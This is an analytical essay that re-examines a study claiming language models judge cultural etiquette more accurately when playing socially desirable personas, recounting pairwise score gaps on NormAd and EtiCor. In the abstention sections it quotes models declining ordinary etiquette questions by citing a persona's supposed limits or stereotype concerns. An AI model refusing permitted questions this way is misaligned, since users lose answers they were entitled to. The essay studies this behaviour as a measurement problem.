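# Do language models score higher when they play socially desirable personas? Evidence from tests of cultural knowledge

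## Personas, tests of cultural norms, and what "socially desirable" means

Persona prompting means telling a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to answer as a particular sort of person, such as a doctor, an old person or a woman. Developers use it to give chatbots a role. Researchers also use it to look for bias. If a model rates table manners differently when answering as a cleaner than as an engineer, they infer that it has picked up some assumption about cleaners and engineers.

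Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?*, applied the method to questions about cultural norms. They gave four models 34 personas in turn and asked whether various behaviours were acceptable in a given country or region. They reported that models tend to answer more accurately when playing personas that society values more, such as an attractive person rather than an unattractive one, and attributed much of the difference to stereotypes.

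If socially desirable personas do score higher on a test of cultural knowledge, it is unclear whether the test still measures what a model knows about a culture. Assigning a persona doesn't change the model, so the same network, with the same stored information, answers as both the attractive person and the unattractive one. Any difference between their scores therefore comes from something other than stored knowledge.

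### What a persona prompt looks like

A persona is an identity that the model receives before the question. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) defines persona-assigned models as models conditioned "at inference time" by instructions in the prompt, that is, without retraining. Researchers usually write a persona template, one or two sentences with a blank, and fill the blank with each identity in turn.

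One prompt from Kamruzzaman and colleagues begins with two sentences from a template: "Adopt the identity of a woman. Answer the question while staying in strict accordance ..." The model must then read a story and judge whether the character's action is socially acceptable in India, replying only "yes", "no" or "neutral". In the story, Sarah goes to a friend's home for dinner and starts eating with her left hand when the food arrives. The prompt ends with the question "Was what she did socially acceptable?"

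The gold label (the answer the test counts as correct) is "no", because people in India generally consider eating with the left hand disrespectful. Meta's Llama 3.1 answered "no" when playing a woman and "yes" when playing a man, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. This one story, chosen for illustration, shows that a persona can change an answer, but not how often this happens or which personas do better.

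The study also used two other templates, and took all three from earlier work on reasoning by Shashank Gupta and colleagues. One has the model take a role and stay true to its "characteristics and attributes". The other requires responses to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". Under that wording, a model that does badly as someone who never finished high school may be following the instruction. Its score would then reflect what it assumes such a person knows, and would not show what the model itself knows about etiquette.

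Studies of this kind often compare a persona's score with a no-persona baseline, in which the model answers the same questions without the persona template. They also often compare matched pairs of personas that differ only in one trait, such as an able-bodied person and a physically disabled person. Matched pairs are the fairer test of the claim about desirability because both prompts include a persona instruction.

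Giving the model an identity is also different from telling it about the person it is talking to. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the literature into role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, and personalization, where it belongs to the user. "You are a physically disabled person" is a role-playing prompt, and "the user is a physically disabled person" is a personalization prompt. Kamruzzaman and colleagues cite the demand for personalized models as a reason for their study, but all their persona prompts assign the identity to the model, so their results don't show whether a disabled user who asks about table manners in Egypt gets a worse answer.

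### NormAd: short stories from 75 countries

The left-hand story comes from *NormAd*, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with gold labels) that Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) built from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource. The Atlas's compilers interview members of communities around the world and have experts check the results.

For each country and each etiquette topic, the researchers had GPT-4-turbo write nine short stories, three for each gold label. In a "yes" story the character follows a norm of the country, and in a "no" story the character breaks one. GPT-4-turbo based the "neutral" stories on norms from a culturally distant group of countries, so that the character neither follows nor breaks a norm of the country in question. The stories name no place, religion or tradition, so the test-taker must rely on whatever context the prompt supplies. GPT-4 then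 checked in three rounds that each story fitted its norm, and rewrote those that did not. Two further checks cut the set from 2,726 stories to 2,633.

In one item, Alice offers Mark a plate of food with her right hand, and the gold label for India is "yes". In another, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed it. The label for Egypt is "no", because a guest there should leave a little food as a sign of abundance. In a third, Alex is having lunch at a friend's house when another friend arrives, and Alex immediately offers the newcomer some of the meal. The label for Mexico is "neutral".

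The correct answer to the Mexican item is "neutral" only because the story has no bearing on the norm attached to it. Most people, asked whether Alex did something socially acceptable, would say yes, and a reader who cannot see the norm has little way of telling "neutral" from "harmless". When Rao and colleagues showed two graduate students the norm along with the story, the students got 98% of the neutral items right. But the benchmark can also supply just the country and an abstract value such as "hygiene in dining", or the country alone. Kamruzzaman and colleagues supplied only the country.

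Rao's team designed NormAd to measure cultural adaptability, the ability to apply norms to a situation, which they distinguish from merely knowing the norms. The task is close to a reading exercise when the prompt includes the norm. If the prompt gives only a country name, the model must both recall the norm and apply it, and you can't tell from a wrong answer which step failed. The best models tested this way, including GPT-4 and a small model from the French company Mistral, scored between 51% and 56%.

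The labels are somewhat noisy. The team showed crowd workers in the United States, Mexico and India a sample of 300 stories with their norms, and the majority verdict matched the gold label for 87% of them. A gap of one or two percentage points between personas is small compared with the remaining 13%, although disputable labels do not by themselves favour one persona over another.

### EtiCor: one-sentence rules from five regions

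*EtiCor* (Dwivedi, Lavania and Modi, 2023) is larger and simpler, with 36,347 English sentences about etiquette in five regions: East Asia, India, Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and North America and Europe. The researchers collected text from government-aided websites, tour guides, magazines and tweets, removed duplicates, condensed long passages and labelled each sentence as acceptable or not acceptable in its region. About a fifth of the sentences already began with words like "do" or "do not", so they needed no judgement.

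A typical East Asian item describes pointing a chopstick at someone during dinner and is labeled "not acceptable". An Indian item, "Eating with bare hands is common practice here", is labeled "acceptable". Kamruzzaman and colleagues asked their models whether each sentence describes good etiquette or a socially acceptable norm in the region, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as answers.

Other items have questionable labels. One Indian sentence states that yawning in public is impolite and that you must cover your mouth. It is labelled "not acceptable", presumably because of the yawning. A model that reads the sentence as advice will reasonably answer "yes" and be marked wrong. Dwivedi, Singh and Modi (2025) have since published a successor, *EtiCor++*, with 47,720 sentences. They removed some noisy items by hand and added cultures missing from the original, including China, Russia and the Maori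 of New Zealand. The persona study used the original corpus.

### What guessing would score

A model that picks uniformly at random among *k* allowed answers will be right 1/*k* of the time on average, however the gold labels are distributed. A model that always gives the same answer will be right as often as that answer appears among the gold labels. Both figures can be calculated from the published label counts.

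| | NormAd | EtiCor |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 2,633 stories | 36,347 sentences |
| Places | 75 countries | 5 regions |
| Allowed answers | yes, no, neutral | yes, no |
| Gold labels | 943 yes (36%), 875 no (33%), 815 neutral (31%) | 21,081 acceptable (58%), 15,266 not acceptable (42%) |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Always "yes" | 36% | 58% |

So 55% is a respectable distance above chance on NormAd, while on EtiCor it is worse than a program that prints "yes" every time.

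The share of acceptable sentences in EtiCor also differs by region. It is 69% for North America and Europe and 52% for India. A model that tends to answer "yes" would therefore score higher on the West than on India, even with no cultural knowledge of either. Dwivedi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored 62% for North America and Europe and 52% for India, and they suggested that Western training data explained the higher Western score. That may well be right, but a tendency to answer "yes" would produce a gap in the same direction, and accuracy alone cannot separate the two explanations.

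Scores can also fall below the guessing line, because the figures in the table assume that every reply is one of the allowed answers. Models sometimes decline to answer (an abstention) or give a reply that fits no label. Dwivedi and colleagues reported that Delphi, a model trained specifically on social norms, had 68% accuracy on EtiCor with abstentions left out and 61% with abstentions counted as errors.

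### Two meanings of "socially desirable"

A trait is socially desirable to the extent that a society values it. In a matched pair of personas, the socially desirable one has the more valued trait. In much of the West, for example, a thin persona is more socially desirable than a fat one.

Psychologists more often use the phrase to describe how people answer questionnaires. *The conceptual link between social desirability and cultural normativity* (Bou Malham and Saucier, 2016) describes socially desirable responding as giving the answer that looks good instead of the accurate one. Language models do something similar. In late 2023, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave models a 100-item personality test in batches of different sizes (*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*). When GPT-4 was given twenty questions at once instead of one, its answers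 moved towards the flattering end of each trait (more conscientious, less neurotic, and so on) by an average of 1.2 standard deviations of human scores.

In that experiment the model was describing itself, and there was no answer key. In the persona experiments, the prompt gives the model an identity with a desirable trait, and its answers to questions about Sarah's left hand are scored against a key. A model could have either tendency without the other, so Salecha's result is not evidence for or against the claim about personas.

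The first meaning is complicated because societies disagree about what to value. Bou Malham and Saucier call it unresolved whether the same characteristics are desirable everywhere. Nations seem to rank broad values fairly similarly, with benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, but they agree less about specific behaviour.

One of the study's matched pairs differs in body size, and views on which body size is desirable vary a good deal across cultures. *Influence of aesthetic beauty models on body image in indigenous communities* reviews research that describes being "chubby" as normal and a marker of prosperity in Mayan communities of Guatemala and Yucatán. Thin ideals may be stronger in China than in the West and weaker in West Africa, according to *Examining body appreciation in six countries*. Views can also differ within one country. *Experimental manipulation of muscularity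 preferences through visual diet and associative learning* cites work in which urban Thais associated a high body mass index with poor health and low fertility, while rural Thais associated it with the opposite.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that desirability differs between cultures but use a Western ranking. They argue that models learn from text that leans Western, so the models should rank personas in a similar way. They cite Western research linking thinness, good looks and higher social standing to perceived competence. Psychologists call it the halo effect when people infer unrelated good qualities from one good trait. The argument is plausible, but it remains an assumption because the study did not measure how the four models rank the personas.

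The assumption matters a lot on NormAd because only 8% of its stories belong to English-speaking countries, and about half belong to the African-Islamic world and to West and South Asia. The templates also don't include where the persona lives, so a model playing "a fat person" might be playing a Texan or a Guatemalan.

Several of the study's personas have no clear order of social desirability. Even by Western standards, neither "a man" nor "a woman", the pair in the paper's title, is obviously the more desirable identity. "A well-traveled person" and "a homebound person" pose a different problem, because travel might teach someone about foreign manners, and the researchers accept that a difference in scores there could be warranted. A fair test of the claim would rank each pair before anyone looks at the scores, and would leave out pairs whose trait has a sensible connection to cultural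 knowledge.

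## The study behind the claim, checked pair by pair

Kamruzzaman and colleagues posted a first version of their paper in September 2024. The final version appeared in March 2026, in the proceedings of a workshop on multilingual and multicultural evaluation. It lists the accuracy of every persona with every model on both datasets, so readers can check each matched pair and count how often the socially desirable persona scores higher.

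The count supports part of the claim. In three of the four models, the attractive, thin, able-bodied, light-skinned and upper-class personas almost always score higher than their opposites, mostly by small margins. But in those models the engineer usually scores lower than the cleaner, and the high-income persona usually scores lower than the low-income one. The fourth model, Mistral, mostly gives the opposite results.

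### Thirty-four personas, four models

The 34 personas fall into 12 groups. Seven groups contain a single pair: disability, age, body size, race, skin tone, beauty and income. The other five groups are larger: gender has five personas (man, woman, transgender man, transgender woman, non-binary person), education has five, profession has four, social class has three, and "cultural awareness" has three (culturally aware, well-traveled, homebound). In these larger groups, the result can depend on which two personas someone chooses to compare.

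Most of the personas come from earlier studies. The researchers added the professions, the cultural-awareness group and the attractive and unattractive persons themselves.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and three models whose weights anyone can download: Meta's Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B. The published paper lists the downloadable models at 70 billion, 27 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), respectively. All four date from 2023 or 2024.

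Each model received every question in 102 versions, one for each combination of 34 personas and three templates. That makes about 269,000 replies per model on NormAd alone. The researchers removed the replies they identified as abstentions, then scored each persona by its average accuracy over the three templates. They left all model settings at their defaults, which normally allow some randomness in the choice of words. Rao and colleagues had set the randomness to zero when they first tested models on NormAd.

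The researchers used three wordings of the task question for the no-persona baseline. They also tried a control persona, "a human", whose scores were within two points of the baseline for every model on both datasets.

### What the averages show

| Model | NormAd, no persona | NormAd, average persona | EtiCor, no persona | EtiCor, average persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 45.75 | 46.06 | 54.00 | 59.23 |
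| Gemma 2 | 57.50 | 56.87 | 55.00 | 66.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.52 | 30.45 | 12.46 | 35.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.03 | 55.74 | 73.64 | 72.12 |

On NormAd, an average persona makes little difference to Llama's or Gemma's score and lowers GPT-4o-mini's by about two points. Mistral's score nearly doubles, but from a baseline far below random guessing, which suggests that many of its replies were unusable. In the tests by Rao and colleagues, a Mistral model of the same size scored above 50% on the same stories when the prompt named the country.

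In the EtiCor column, all 34 personas with a specific social identity raise Gemma's accuracy by 7 to 13 points, including the fat person, the cleaner and the person who never finished high school. "A human" lowers it by half a point. So Gemma scores higher with any specific social identity, and the differences between desirable and undesirable personas are small compared with that gain.

The baseline itself may be part of the explanation. In the paper's breakdown by region, all twenty no-persona scores for EtiCor are multiples of 0.05, as percentages calculated from 2,000 sentences would be. Only four of the twenty matching scores with personas are multiples of 0.05, about as many as chance would produce. The paper doesn't mention a smaller sample for the baseline, but if there was one, the models answered different sets of sentences with and without personas. That possibility is a good reason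 to rely on comparisons between two personas.

The summary averages also don't quite match the detailed results. The 34 individual figures for Llama on NormAd average about 45.3, but the summary lists 46.06. Personas slightly help Llama on NormAd according to the summary, but slightly hurt it according to the individual figures. For GPT-4o-mini, the individual figures average about 0.8 points higher than the summary on both datasets.

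### What the researchers concluded

Kamruzzaman and colleagues illustrate their claim about desirability with the attractive, thin and able-bodied personas. They describe the physically disabled persona's lower scores as ableism and the male persona's lower scores as a widespread gender bias. As evidence that stereotypes cause the gaps, they point to abstentions that mention the persona's supposed limits.

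The paper also reports some exceptions. Most of the models scored higher when playing a low-income person than a high-income one, and the homebound persona scored higher than the researchers expected. Neither exception appears in the abstract, which describes a general trend.

A later paper on interpersonal advice, *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), cites the study for the weaker claim that the choice of persona can shift judgements about cultural norms. The tables support that claim well. Support for the stronger claim, that the shift follows social desirability, depends on which pairs of personas are compared.

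### The count

The paper reports each persona's score as a difference from the no-persona baseline, so subtracting one persona's figure from the other's gives the gap between the two. On NormAd, for example, Gemma scores 0.16 points above its baseline as an attractive person and 3.86 points below it as an unattractive one, a gap of 4.02 points.

The next table gives these gaps for eight pairs. The first persona in each pair is the more desirable one under the Western ranking that the study assumes, and a positive number means that it scored higher.

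| Pair | NormAd: Llama | Gemma | Mistral | GPT-4o-mini | EtiCor: Llama | Gemma | Mistral | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive / unattractive | +1.61 | +4.02 | −4.70 | +1.43 | +0.39 | +2.02 | +4.08 | −0.24 |
| Thin / fat | +0.71 | +3.76 | −4.40 | +3.16 | +3.52 | +3.83 | −0.67 | +1.31 |
| Able-bodied / physically disabled | +1.64 | +1.68 | −4.22 | +5.60 | +3.69 | +0.70 | −3.77 | +3.18 |
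| Light-skinned / dark-skinned | +0.52 | +0.88 | −5.03 | +1.87 | +1.49 | +0.60 | −4.72 | +1.02 |
| Upper-class / lower-class | +0.59 | +0.20 | −7.21 | +1.63 | +0.63 | +0.13 | −6.77 | +0.52 |
| Engineer / cleaner | +1.07 | +0.09 | +18.73 | −1.05 | −1.19 | −0.37 | +13.47 | −1.30 |
| Doctorate / less than high school | −0.02 | −0.13 | −5.41 | +0.82 | +1.58 | +2.89 | −4.06 | +2.59 |
| High income / low income | −0.86 | −1.43 | +4.39 | +0.63 | −3.95 | −2.52 | +3.89 | −0.12 |

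The desirable persona scores higher in 41 of the 64 comparisons. If desirability made no difference, we would expect about 32. But the same four models answer the same questions throughout, so the comparisons aren't independent, and 41 is weaker evidence than it would be from 64 separate experiments.

Mistral accounts for 16 of the comparisons, and the desirable persona scores higher in only 5 of them. There is a reason to leave Mistral out that has nothing to do with desirability, although excluding a model after seeing its results is usually bad practice. It scores below random guessing on EtiCor with every one of the 34 personas, so its accuracy can hardly be a measure of how well it judges etiquette. Its scores also vary far more between personas than the other models' scores do. On NormAd, they range from about 16% as a Black person to 42% as an engineer, while no other model's range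 exceeds 8 points.

| Pair | Wins, all models | Wins without Mistral | Average gap, all models | Average gap without Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive / unattractive | 6 of 8 | 5 of 6 | +1.1 | +1.5 |
| Thin / fat | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 | +1.4 | +2.7 |
| Able-bodied / physically disabled | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 | +1.1 | +2.7 |
| Light-skinned / dark-skinned | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 | −0.4 | +1.1 |
| Upper-class / lower-class | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 | −1.3 | +0.6 |
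| Engineer / cleaner | 4 of 8 | 2 of 6 | +3.7 | −0.5 |
| Doctorate / less than high school | 4 of 8 | 4 of 6 | −0.2 | +1.3 |
| High income / low income | 3 of 8 | 1 of 6 | 0.0 | −1.4 |

Without Mistral, the desirable persona wins 36 of 48 comparisons. It wins 29 of the 30 in the first five pairs, losing only by a quarter of a point when GPT-4o-mini plays the attractive persona on EtiCor. This is the study's best evidence for the claim, and it is stronger than the count with all four models suggests.

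In the averages over the study's four models, the desirable persona has its largest lead in the engineer and cleaner pair, and the upper-class persona appears to do worse than the lower-class one. Both results reverse when Mistral, an erratic model, is left out, so a ranking of pairs based on the four-model averages would mostly reflect Mistral.

### How big the gaps are

Eleven of the 29 wins are by less than one point, and five of those are in the social-class pair. Gemma's upper-class persona leads by only 0.20 points on NormAd, or about five stories out of 2,633. The wins for the thin and able-bodied personas are larger. The largest is 5.60 points, or about 147 stories, for GPT-4o-mini's able-bodied persona on NormAd.

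The desirable personas don't do especially well on NormAd either. Llama, Gemma and GPT-4o-mini score within about a point of their no-persona scores when playing an attractive person, and 1.9, 3.9 and 2.6 points below them when playing an unattractive one. Results for the thin and fat personas are similar, except that Llama loses less than a point as a fat person. GPT-4o-mini drops 7.3 points as a physically disabled person and 1.7 as an able-bodied one.

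GPT-4o-mini shows a similar pattern on EtiCor, where all five desirable personas are within half a point of the baseline and the physically disabled persona is 3.5 points below it. In these results, mostly, some less valued personas lower the score and their desirable counterparts barely change it, so the phrase "score higher when they play desirable personas" is slightly misleading.

The pattern is different for Llama and Gemma on EtiCor, where nearly every persona raises their scores and the desirable ones raise them more. The only exception for Llama is the physically disabled persona, which leaves its score almost exactly at the baseline.

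### Engineers, graduates and the rich

The link between a persona's standing and the model's score is less clear for professions, degrees and incomes than for looks, which counts against the idea that models do better in proportion to a persona's standing.

In the first version of the paper, the researchers listed "an engineer" among the socially desirable personas that score well, but they left it out of the corresponding sentence in the published version. The engineer's large lead over the cleaner comes entirely from Mistral, where it is 18.7 points on NormAd and 13.5 on EtiCor. In the other three models, the gap is at most 1.3 points in either direction, and the cleaner scores higher in four of the six comparisons.

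The count changes a little with different professions. The doctor persona scores higher than the cleaner in five of the eight comparisons. Without Mistral, whose gaps are all smaller than 0.7 points, the doctor scores higher in three of six. Llama's highest-scoring persona on NormAd, out of all 34, is the security guard.

For income, the less socially desirable persona usually scores higher. Without Mistral, the low-income persona wins five of six comparisons, and on EtiCor it leads by 4.0 points with Llama and 2.5 with Gemma. Those gaps are about as large as the ones the researchers treat as evidence of bias against fat or disabled personas. The income results are hard to reconcile with those for social class, where the upper-class persona wins every comparison outside Mistral. "A high-income person" and "an upper-class person" describe nearly the same person, at least in the West, and a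 general preference for high status should favour both.

The social-class group also includes a middle-class persona, which allows a stricter check. If accuracy rose with status, this persona should score between the other two. It does in only one of the eight comparisons, GPT-4o-mini on NormAd. It scores lowest of the three on both datasets with Llama and Gemma, and highest with Mistral.

Education fits the claim better. Excluding Mistral, the doctorate persona scores higher in four of six comparisons and loses the other two by so little that they are effectively ties. GPT-4o-mini on NormAd puts all five education levels in the expected order, from 0.74 points below the baseline for less than high school to 0.08 above it for a doctorate, though the whole range is less than a point. Education could also reasonably affect what a person knows about foreign manners, so a gap between education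 levels is weaker evidence of stereotyping than a gap between a thin person and a fat one.

The pattern is clearest for physical traits (looks, size, disability and skin tone). It holds for social class only by very small margins and doesn't hold for profession or income, so "socially desirable" is too broad a name for it.

### Pairs with no agreed order, or with a disputed one

The paper's title mentions a woman and a man, and the score gap between those two personas is one of the larger ones in the paper. The next table shows this pair and several others that the first count left out. A positive number again means that the first persona scored higher.

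| Pair | NormAd: Llama | Gemma | Mistral | GPT-4o-mini | EtiCor: Llama | Gemma | Mistral | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman / man | +4.22 | +4.31 | +13.62 | +0.11 | +0.69 | +4.60 | +17.28 | −0.26 |
| Woman / transgender woman | +1.91 | +3.92 | +6.72 | +5.39 | +0.67 | +2.09 | +11.86 | +1.70 |
| Man / transgender man | −1.56 | −0.21 | −12.36 | +5.57 | +0.76 | −2.09 | −9.20 | +3.86 |
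| White / Black | +0.71 | +0.44 | +7.81 | +0.46 | −0.37 | −0.31 | +5.71 | +0.19 |
| Young / old | −0.84 | +0.20 | +6.99 | +0.60 | +0.07 | +0.14 | +6.68 | −0.45 |
| Well-traveled / homebound | +0.52 | +2.07 | −3.62 | +0.92 | +1.31 | +2.18 | −0.63 | +2.42 |

The woman persona outscores the man persona in seven of eight comparisons. Without Mistral, her average lead is 2.3 points, which is larger than the attractive persona's lead over the unattractive one. "A man" scores lowest of all 34 personas for Llama on NormAd and for Gemma on EtiCor, below the fat, unattractive and disabled personas.

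This result is hard to explain by social desirability. Women would have to be valued above men in Western text, and by a wider margin than attractive people are valued above unattractive people. A stereotype about skill seems more likely, since people often assume that women know more about manners. That stereotype is about competence at etiquette and has little to do with how much society values the persona. The two explanations make the same prediction for some pairs, but different predictions for the man and woman.

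The results for the transgender personas also differ by gender. The woman outscores the transgender woman in all eight comparisons, and no other pair in these tables has the same persona ahead every time. The man outscores the transgender man in only three, two of them with GPT-4o-mini, in large part because the man's own scores are low. With either transgender persona, GPT-4o-mini scores about seven points below its baseline on NormAd, and the researchers suggest that stories from some Muslim-majority countries explain part of that drop.

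Outside Mistral, the persona's race makes almost no difference to scores. The White persona scores higher in four of six comparisons and the Black persona in two, with every gap under one point. Out of all 34 personas, Llama scores highest on EtiCor as a Black person. This makes the skin tone result more puzzling, because the light-skinned persona scores higher than the dark-skinned one in all six comparisons. "Dark-skinned" seems to lower scores in a way that "Black" does not, so the gap may depend as much on the phrase as on the group it refers to.

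The homebound persona's scores also surprised the researchers. It beats the no-persona baseline in six of eight comparisons and the attractive person in five of eight, including all four on NormAd. Few people would call being homebound desirable, and someone who never leaves home might be expected to know little about table manners in Egypt. Kamruzzaman and colleagues suggest that models may not apply the same stereotypes to homebound people as to other undesirable groups. That may be right, but the explanation covers the groups with low scores and exempts the one with high scores, so these results can't test it.

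The well-traveled persona outscores the homebound one, as one would expect, in every comparison with models other than Mistral, by 1.6 points on average. It also has the highest accuracy on each dataset, 59.99% on NormAd with Gemma and 74.61% on EtiCor with GPT-4o-mini. Models do seem to respond to what a persona would plausibly know, which makes sense for a trait like travel experience.

### Two versions of the paper

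The first version and the published paper describe what is recognisably the same experiment, but they disagree about some basic facts.

| | First version, 2024 | Published version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personas, according to the abstract | 36 | 34 |
| Llama model | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters |
| Llama's average scores | the same in both versions | the same in both versions |
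| Llama on NormAd as a young person, against the baseline | +1.70 | −1.70 |
| With a bachelor's degree | +1.60 | −1.60 |
| With a doctorate | +0.88 | −0.88 |
| Abstentions by GPT-4o-mini | none seen | two quoted as examples |
| Abstentions by Gemma on EtiCor as a physically disabled person | 29 replies | 7.2% of replies |

Two models, one almost nine times the size of the other, are unlikely to have the same average accuracy to two decimal places on two datasets, both with and without personas. At least one version of the paper must therefore name the wrong Llama model for its scores. The published paper does not explain why the model's description changed, or why several differences kept their exact size but changed sign.

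The sign changes affect the count slightly. In the published table, Llama scores 0.02 points lower on NormAd with a doctorate than with less than a high school education. If the doctorate's figure were +0.88 and the other stayed as published, the doctorate would lead by 1.74 points, and its total would rise from four wins to five. The young persona would likewise beat the old one instead of losing to it. In the first version, the researchers wrote that all the models favoured the young persona on NormAd and called this ageism. The published figures for Llama contradict that, and the published discussion of bias doesn't mention age.

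The last row concerns the evidence for stereotypes more than the accuracy scores. EtiCor has about 36,000 sentences, so 7.2% of a single pass would be roughly 2,600 replies, while 29 replies would be less than 0.1%. Abstentions could matter a great deal to an explanation of the gaps if the rate was 7.2%, but hardly at all if it was below 0.1%.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues write that models become less sensitive to the wording of prompts, including personas, as they get larger, and they attribute Mistral's instability to its small size. That explanation depends on Llama being the large model. If Llama's scores came from the version with 8 billion parameters, the two models were nearly equal in size, and size could not explain why the spread across personas on NormAd was 5 points for Llama and 26 for Mistral.

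The researchers also changed what they counted as a bias. In 2024 they held that the judgement of a norm should ideally stay the same whatever the persona, because acceptability depends on the place the norm comes from. By 2026 they allowed differences that are "well-warranted by the personas", such as those between homebound and well-traveled people. The later standard is more reasonable, but someone has to decide for each pair whether a gap is warranted, which is easy for body size and much harder for education.

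The main pattern holds without Llama. For Gemma and GPT-4o-mini alone, the desirable persona scores higher in 19 of 20 comparisons across the pairs for beauty, body size, disability, skin tone and social class. The discrepancies are a good reason to set Llama's figures aside until someone reruns them. The other columns are also somewhat less reliable, because GPT-4o-mini's summary averages don't match its individual scores either. An error of a point or so would reverse most of the results for class and several of those for skin tone. Only a larger error would reverse GPT-4o-mini's gaps for the disabled persona or Gemma's for the fat one.

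## Separating knowledge from refusals, unusable answers and yes-saying

Even if every score in the published tables is correct, a persona could change a model's accuracy without changing how well the model tells good manners from bad. The model might refuse to answer more often, reply in a form that the scoring program can't read, or be more inclined to say "yes". Any of these can look like a loss of knowledge in an accuracy table, and each needs its own check.

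### Abstentions that blame the persona

Kamruzzaman and colleagues read the replies and found cases where models declined to answer because of their assigned identity. Playing a physically disabled person, GPT-4o-mini replied that it "may not have the same understanding of social norms" as someone without disabilities. Mistral, playing someone who never finished high school, described itself as "just a lowly student" who knew little about etiquette. Llama declined one question, saying that a man might lack women's understanding of emotions.

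The published paper prints nine abstentions, of which six tie the persona to some lack of ability and three don't. In those three, Gemma, playing a physically disabled person, cited a limited understanding of norms and a lack of "real-time information" without mentioning disability. Llama replied that it could not give a transgender man's perspective, and Mistral that being a transgender woman was "not relevant" to judging the norm. In the first version of the paper, Kamruzzaman and colleagues also reported that models playing Black, White and dark-skinned people often declined because the request relied on "harmful stereotypes about race". Objecting to a stereotype is hardly evidence that a model holds one, so researchers need to read the abstentions as well as count them.

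Abstentions are also hard to count. The researchers searched the replies for phrases such as "sorry", "cannot" and "do not". This search can wrongly flag an answer such as "No, guests do not sit down first" and miss a real abstention. When Gemma played an unattractive person, it replied that it might not be good at situations requiring charm. That reply contains none of the search phrases the paper lists as examples.

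The published paper gives abstention rates only for Gemma on EtiCor. The highest is the physically disabled persona's 7.2%, far above anything in the first version's counts, such as these:

| Persona | EtiCor: Llama | Gemma | Mistral | NormAd: Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender man | 8 | 53 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Black | 12 | 42 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Physically disabled | 11 | 29 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
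| Fat | 7 | 27 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| White | 8 | 24 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Thin | 9 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Even the largest of these counts, 53, is about 0.15% of EtiCor's sentences. On NormAd, Gemma abstained four times as a thin person and four times as a fat person, yet it scored 3.76 points higher as a thin person, a difference of about 99 stories.

Even if the 7.2% is right, abstentions can affect the reported gaps only by changing which questions are scored, because the researchers left them out of the accuracy figures. Playing a physically disabled person, Gemma scored 63.49% on the EtiCor sentences it answered. Had it also answered the missing 7.2%, its accuracy would have been between 58.9% (all wrong) and 66.1% (all right). The able-bodied persona's 64.19% is within that range, so including the missing answers could have widened the 0.70-point gap or eliminated it.

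At that rate, counting abstentions as errors would widen the 0.70-point gap to about 5.3 points if the able-bodied persona never abstained. The first version doesn't mention excluding abstentions but gives the same score for this persona, 63.49%. Either the researchers used the same rule both times, or there were too few abstentions to affect the result.

### Does the stereotype also act silently?

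Kamruzzaman and colleagues argue that an abstention reveals an association, such as one between disability and poor social understanding, and that the same association probably lowers accuracy when the model gives a plain "yes" or "no". They don't claim that abstentions lower the scores directly. They also argue that a neutral safety mechanism would make models decline equally often for every persona, whereas attractive and able-bodied personas rarely abstain, and no model gave being attractive as a reason it could answer.

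The unevenness is weaker evidence than it seems, since safety training might make a model especially cautious about marginalised identities. Gemma also abstained 24 times when playing the White persona, twice as many as when playing the thin persona, which fits caution about race better than it fits low status.

The idea of a silent stereotype is plausible and can be roughly tested. If abstentions and wrong answers have the same source, models that abstain more for a persona should also lose more accuracy with it. The few figures available don't fit this pattern. On EtiCor, Gemma abstains most often as the physically disabled persona, but its accuracy gap between the able-bodied and disabled personas is less than a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's 3.18 points, even though the researchers initially saw no abstentions from GPT-4o-mini. Llama abstains most often as the Black persona, which is also its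 most accurate persona on that dataset. Mistral scored 4.06 points higher there as a "lowly student" than as a person with a doctorate.

These results don't rule out a stereotype that affects Gemma's answers without being stated in them. The counts are small, and excluding abstentions may remove the questions Gemma would have done worst on. But quotations from replies that contain no answer can't show why the other replies were wrong.

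Models also abstain without a persona. Dwivedi and colleagues asked Falcon-40B, an open model with 40 billion parameters, about the EtiCor sentences and got 2,593 replies (7.1%) with no answer or an unclear one. For India the share was 18%, and the main reason given in the replies was a lack of regional knowledge. So a statement of ignorance from a disabled persona means little until we know how often the same model makes one with no persona.

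The Falcon results also show how much leaving out abstentions can raise a score. With abstentions left out, the model scored 71% on India, its second-best region of five. If we count them as errors, it scores about 58% and India falls to fourth.

A study can deal with all this fairly easily. It can report the abstention rate for every persona and for the no-persona baseline, and calculate accuracy both with abstentions excluded and with abstentions counted as errors. It can also compare two personas only on the questions that both answered. If a gap in accuracy remains under all three methods, it doesn't come from abstentions.

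### Replies that can't be scored

Mistral scored 12.46% on EtiCor without a persona, which is so far below guessing that poor judgement can't explain it. If all its answers had been readable, reversing them would have given the right answer 87.5% of the time. Most of its replies probably matched neither "yes" nor "no".

The keyword search would not have removed all such replies. "It depends on the family" contains no apology or refusal, and neither does a paragraph about dining customs. If the scoring program compares a reply like that with the gold label, it counts as wrong. The program could also be too strict, for example by rejecting "Yes." because of the capital letter or the full stop. Whatever the cause, when unusable replies count as errors,

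score = valid-answer rate × accuracy on valid answers.

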